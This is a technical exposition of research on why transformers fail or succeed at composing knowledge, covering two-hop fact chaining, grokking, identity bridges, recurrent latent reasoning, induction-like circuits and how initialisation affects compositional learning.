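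The symbolised prompts of Song and colleagues used familiar characters in an unfamiliar role. The characters have trained embeddings, differ clearly from one another, and are ones that language models often have to output. The prompts didn't test symbols with untrained or nearly identical embeddings, or symbols that a model has learned never to output. The small copying experiment, which used the same 64 tokens in training and testing, didn't test these either.

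Researchers could run a harder test by using Gemma 3's unused tokens as the category labels in the lettuce prompt. They would measure both the attention to the correct earlier label and the probability of that label as the next token. High attention with a low probability would mean that matching works but output fails. They could then replace the unused embeddings with random vectors of ordinary length, which would remove the collapse, and repeat the test. In the small copying model, they could hold out some of the 64 tokens during training and check whether each held-out token still matches its own trace best.

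## Why do transformers often fail to combine facts stored in their weights?

In most of the tasks so far, the prompt contained everything the model had to combine. But to answer a two-hop question, such as where the writer of a song was born, the model has to retrieve two facts from its weights and chain them. In a controlled experiment from 2024, a transformer that had learned to chain some of its facts could not chain the rest, however long it trained. This suggests that stacking attention layers is not enough for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

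### An experiment with invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations at random. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-hop fact follows from two of these by the rule

$$(h, r_1, b)\ \text{and}\ (b, r_2, t)\ \Rightarrow\ (h, r_1, r_2, t).$$

In their example, Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, so Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity $b$, which is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

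They split the single facts into groups of 95 and 5 per cent. They then trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on two-hop examples that used only facts from the larger group. The in-distribution (ID) test used new two-hop questions about the larger group, and the OOD test used two-hop questions about the smaller one. The model had therefore been trained on every fact it needed for the OOD test, but never as part of a two-hop example.

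The model trained on 7.2 two-hop examples for each fact in the larger group. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its ID accuracy had not exceeded 9.2 per cent by then. ID accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay called grokking. OOD accuracy stayed at zero throughout 2 million steps. Larger models and larger sets of facts gave the same result.

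The delay makes sense if we compare how much the model has to store in each case. A model that memorises everything stores 38,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop facts. A model that chains facts needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 76,000. The model memorises first, but weight decay and the general tendency of training towards simpler solutions gradually favour the smaller store. In line with this, more weight decay sped up grokking.

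### Why the model needs two copies

Wang and colleagues traced the in-distribution circuit by activation patching and converting intermediate vectors directly into predictions. By layer 5, the position of $r_1$ holds the bridge entity (Michelle) and the position of $r_2$ holds the second relation (born in). Later layers combine the two and retrieve 1964.

The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. A layer can use only the facts in its own weights, so a fact needed in both roles has to be stored twice. Two-hop training examples reward the model for storing in-distribution facts in the upper layers. Training doesn't reward it for storing out-of-distribution facts there, because it only tests those facts one at a time, and the lower layers are enough for that.

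On OOD questions, the bridge entity and the second relation still reached their usual positions by layer 5, so the first hop had worked. The model failed only at the second hop, where the upper layers didn't contain the fact they had to supply. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that composing layers brings OOD generalisation, because the model failed even though it had learned a circuit that chains facts.

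The same kind of transformer did generalise OOD when the task was to compare two facts. The model learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to tell whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. One tenth of the facts never appeared in a training comparison, yet after grokking the model compared these correctly too. Its lower layers retrieved both values in parallel, each at the position of its entity, and its upper layers compared them. Because all the lookups happened in the same layers, the model needed only one copy of each fact.

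Wang and colleagues infer from the circuit where the facts are stored, and other experiments support the inference. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites two of them. In a 2025 study led by Jiaran Ye, models could answer two-hop questions when only the first fact was missing from the two-hop questions in training, but not when the second was. In a 2024 study of pretrained language models led by Eden Biran, copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected the answers to up to 66 per cent of the two-hop questions the models had got wrong, as we would expect if the missing fact was stored in an earlier layer.

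### Why induction avoids this problem

Both steps of the copying circuit read from the prompt. The previous-token head's output stays in the residual stream, so it hardly matters which later layer does the matching.

A model can use a fact stored in a layer's weights only while that layer runs. The lower layers can look up Michelle's birth year if the question names her. But if the model has to work out that the question is about Michelle, her name emerges only around layer 5, after the lower layers have run.

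This suggests that two steps can be composed only if the output of the first is in a form and a place that the second can read. An induction circuit meets this condition for all familiar tokens because its matching matrix works the same way for all of them. With stored facts, the condition can hold for one fact and fail for another.

Even with the facts in the prompt, the model in *In-Context Algebra* often failed when it had to chain three of them.

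### Storing the facts where the second hop needs them

Venuto and Venuto changed the training data so that every single fact also appeared in the position it would have as a second hop. They did this by putting a meaningless placeholder token in front:

| Input | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | Barack | wife | born in | 1964 |
| Ordinary single fact | Michelle | born in | | 1964 |
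| Shifted single fact | placeholder | Michelle | born in | 1964 |

In the two-hop question, the lower layers put "Michelle" at position 2. The shifted fact has her name there from the start, so its layout matches what the upper layers receive.

With this change, OOD accuracy rose from near zero to 100 per cent, again after a long delay. The architecture was the same and the training data still contained no two-hop examples with OOD facts, so the original failure is not a fixed limit of the transformer.

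Three further experiments narrow down what is necessary:

- When only the OOD facts appeared in the shifted format, the model didn't generalise OOD.
- When all the ID facts but only some of the OOD facts appeared in it, the model generalised partly.
- When the training data contained no two-hop examples, the model failed on ID questions as well.

The first of these results is surprising if only position matters. A likely explanation is that the shifted format alone doesn't determine where the model stores a fact, since the lower layers can also answer a question that names Michelle at position 2. ID facts appear both in this format and in two-hop examples, so they could teach the model to treat the two alike. Venuto and Venuto suggest a similar link, but their evidence is based on accuracy, which doesn't show which layers store the OOD facts.

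The main results come from a small, dense set of facts with 200 entities and 20 relations. On the full-size set, OOD accuracy had begun to rise but had not reached 100 per cent when training stopped. The remedy is also laborious because the training data must present every fact in every position where the model might need it.

Wang and colleagues instead made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that any fact available at the first hop was also available at the second. This model did generalise out of distribution, though much more slowly than in distribution. Because the change removes the need to store two copies of each fact, its success is good evidence for their explanation.

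### Making the first answer readable

The bridge entity can also be in the wrong form. A model learns to output "Michelle" from the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle, and to respond to "Michelle" as an input from the fact that Michelle was born in 1964. Learning these two facts doesn't require the model to use similar vectors for "Michelle" as an output and as an input.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this in a GPT-2-style model trained only on single facts. They took the vector the model computed for $(a, r_1)$, whose answer is $b$, and patched it into the position of $b$ in the question $(b, r_2)$. The model could not produce the right answer, $c$, from this vector.

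They then added training examples that map the input $b$ to itself, which they call an identity bridge. With one relation for each hop, several kinds of transformer answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, even though their training included no two-hop examples.

This looks like two-step reasoning, but a model with one layer and uniform attention can do it too. That model adds up the embeddings of the tokens in the question and converts the sum into scores:

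$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_{x \in X} E_x\Big) W_{\text{proj}} .$$

Each token therefore contributes a fixed row of scores, $W_x = E_x W_{\text{proj}}$. For the question $(a_i, r_1, r_2)$, the relations contribute the same scores whatever the subject is, so only the row for $a_i$ can favour the right answer $c_i$ over the other answers. To answer correctly, the model must have linked $a_i$ directly to $c_i$, although no training example paired them.

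The link arises because gradient descent tends to find weights with a small nuclear norm, which in practice means rows that share as much structure as possible. The first hop requires the row for $a_i$ to give $b_i$ a high score, and the second requires the row for $b_i$ to give $c_i$ a high score. The identity example requires the row for $b_i$ to give $b_i$ a high score as well. Both rows now score $b_i$ highly, and keeping the norm small makes them similar in other respects too, so the row for $a_i$ also gives $c_i$ a high score.

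Lin and colleagues prove that, with one relation per hop and many entities, this model answers every two-hop question correctly if its training includes identity examples, and none correctly otherwise. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in its own simplified setting, where the vectors for $a_i$ and $b_i$ align only if training includes identity examples. But identity examples aren't always necessary, since the models of Wang and colleagues, which had two-hop examples to learn from, answered ID questions without them.

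A direct link between subject and answer doesn't indicate which relation the question is about. If each subject has $C$ first-hop relations, it is linked to $C$ answers, so we would expect a model that relies on these links to be right about one time in $C$. When Lin and colleagues raised $C$ from 1 to 9, accuracy fell steadily in both the one-layer model and standard transformers. Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their own task, which has 20 relations that can occur at either hop. Without two-hop examples, the model got no two-hop questions right.

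The first version of the paper, *Identity Bridge*, attributes the success to "shared latent memory", while the revised version calls the one-layer solution a shortcut. The shortcut doesn't fully explain the success, because GPT-2 models that started with smaller random weights reached accuracy above $1/C$. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay also brought the vectors for $(a, r_1)$ closer to those for $b$. Accuracy rose along with this alignment, which suggests that the models were doing something closer to two real steps.

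It is less clear what large language models do. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". On questions the models had learned to answer, the probability of the right city rose, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence of a direct link between the novel and the city. But a model might take the prompt to be about the novel's author, as a human reader would, and then do both hops. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which the answer could sometimes be read from a model's vectors at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, so large models may not always do the hops in order.

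### Running the same layers again

Recurrence, or applying the same layers repeatedly, solves the problem of where facts are stored because every step can use the same weights. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, show that the form of the intermediate results still matters.

Their prompts define variables in terms of others, with all arithmetic modulo 23. For example, if $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$ and $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, then $x_{23}$ is 22, and later formulas may use $x_{23}$. The model has to find the value of every variable. All the information is in the prompt, so this experiment tests longer chains of steps rather than retrieval of stored facts. The researchers trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on up to 128.

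Models trained to write out their steps were nearly perfect on problems with up to 32 variables, but got worse quickly beyond about 40. The recurrent model instead repeats one block of layers, with more repetitions for deeper problems. During training, it gets feedback after each repetition on all the values it should have worked out by then.

This model did better than the one that wrote out its steps, but its accuracy still declined slowly as problems grew. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that accumulate in the vectors until later repetitions can no longer use them. To prevent this, they converted each repetition's result into definite symbols, such as "the value is 22", and then converted those symbols into new vectors. This improved generalisation significantly. When they also corrupted some intermediate values during training, so that the model learned to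 correct mistakes, generalisation became nearly perfect at every problem size they tested.

The repeated block contains a circuit that closely resembles the induction circuit. One attention layer fetches the names of the variables in a formula, and the next uses those names to find their values elsewhere in the sequence. These composed layers generalise to long problems only because the design returns each result to a standard form. The step-by-step feedback also gave the model the procedure, so it didn't have to discover how to divide up the problem.

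### Writing the intermediate result into the text

A language model can get a similar effect by writing its intermediate result as a token. All its layers then process that token in the same form as any other input.

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested this with chains of letters whose values depend on each other. Suppose B is always A plus 1, and C is always B plus 2. The training data contain A with B and B with C, mixed with random letters, but never the full chain. In the test, the model sees one or more worked examples of the full chain and then must continue "A=105" with "B=106" and "C=108".

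A three-layer transformer with three heads per layer, trained on fragments of up to three letters, completed 99.6 per cent of five-letter chains without error. Accuracy was high across tasks when the fragments were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain. Without worked examples, the model rarely completed a chain. It still gave the right value for a letter when the preceding steps were supplied, so the missing information was the order of the letters.

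The model copies that order from the worked examples, using a circuit much like induction. Other attention heads move the value of the preceding letter in the chain to where the model needs it. When Yin and Wang changed a value in the text, a linear classifier could recover the new value from the model's vectors 74 to 84 per cent of the time if it belonged to that preceding letter, but at most 12 per cent of the time if it belonged to another letter.

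Smaller models give mixed evidence on whether this requires two attention layers:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Full chains right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |

Near-perfect accuracy requires at least two layers and two heads, which Yin and Wang conclude are necessary for the ability itself. But a model with one layer and two heads did as well as one with two layers and one head. The single-layer model was much worse at reproducing the order of letters in the training data (13.8 per cent), where random letters interrupt the chains. The test chains contain no random letters, so this model may have used a simpler method that would fail on noisier text.

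### One adder for several kinds of input

Transformers can also handle new combinations in a single pass through the network. In *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), a two-layer transformer with one head per layer adds numbers modulo 59, and either number may be a variable. For example, the prompt may assign 17 to b, and the model must then compute b + 19.

The researchers left about 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers out of the training data. If they left out 1 + 3, they also left out c + 3 wherever c was 1. They kept certain variables out of certain positions in a sum as well. The trained model got 99.4 per cent of the missing pairs right and 99.6 per cent of the sums with a variable in a new position.

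The variable lookup is a modified induction circuit. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up a trace of its variable, and the equals sign picks up the two items to add. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose traces match. If the two numbers are $n$ and $m$, with embeddings $e_n$ and $e_m$, the feedforward network receives approximately

$$W_{OV}^{(2)} e_n + W_{OV}^{(2)} e_m ,$$

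whether the numbers stood in the sum itself or came from variables. Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the model and gave it all pairs of numbers directly, and it added 99.94 per cent of them correctly.

So the lookup outputs its result in exactly the form the adder takes as input. The order in which the model learned the two skills helps explain why. It learned to add plain numbers first, and when it later learned to look up variables, the quickest way to reduce its error was presumably to feed their values into the adder it already had.

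The model also does all its additions in one place, its only feedforward network, which runs after all the attention. One copy of the adder is therefore enough, just as one copy of the facts is enough in the comparison task. To use one sum as an input to another, the model would have to write out the first result or run its layers again.

Even with the adder, the model could reliably sum two variables only when its training included about one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers. It also needed to see at least a quarter of all number pairs to learn addition in general.

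### When does training favour the parts over the pairs?

A model can compose only if it has learned the parts separately. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) that whether a model learns them separately can depend on the size of its random weights at the start of training.

One experiment used four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each prompt contained a number followed by two operations, which gives 16 ordered pairs. The training data had correct answers for 14 pairs, subtracted 6 in total instead of 10 for "subtract 2, subtract 8", and left out "subtract 8, subtract 2". Given 50 and the omitted pair, a model that composes the operations should answer 40, while one that copies the answer for the reverse order should answer 44.

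Models with small starting weights answered 40, and those with larger ones answered 44. With very large starting weights, some models did badly even on the trained pairs. The researchers suggest that small weights have to grow during training, so the model learns the solution that needs the least growth, which is four operations. With larger weights, it instead learns ten separate rules, one for each pair regardless of order.

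Their analysis of attention shows how the two solutions differ. In the models that copied, the first layer merged the two operations before either reached the number. In those that composed, the first layer brought the number to each operation separately, and the second layer combined the results. The two operations can be handled in parallel, like the lookups in the comparison task, because each is a simple shift and neither needs the other's result. The experiment therefore shows that small starting weights favour learning the individual operations, but not that they let a model pass a result from one step to the next.

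*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers functions that the model must infer from examples in the prompt. One GPT-2 model trained on multiples of $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ and $\sin 3x$. A second trained on multiples of the first four, with weighted sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ replacing the multiples of $\sin 3x$.

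Both models fitted the single functions well. The next test used weighted sums of all four functions, which neither model had trained on. After more than 30 examples in the prompt, the average squared error was 0.184 for the model trained only on single functions and 0.0007 for the model trained on one kind of sum. With products of all four functions, the error fell from 0.051 to 0.010 after training on one kind of product, and to 0.007 after training on four.

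The hardest case was composition, $f(g(x))$, where one function's output is the other's input. A fine-tuned LLaMA-3 also failed on new compositions unless its fine-tuning had included a few other compositions, so extensive pretraining on text was not enough to teach it to generalise to new ones.

However, transformers do not always need combined examples, at least for sums. The small GPT-2 model of Kwon and colleagues learned mixtures of cosine functions without them. To compute a sum, a model needs only the separate outputs of its parts, but to compute $f(g(x))$, it has to use $g(x)$, which does not appear in the prompt, as the input to $f$.
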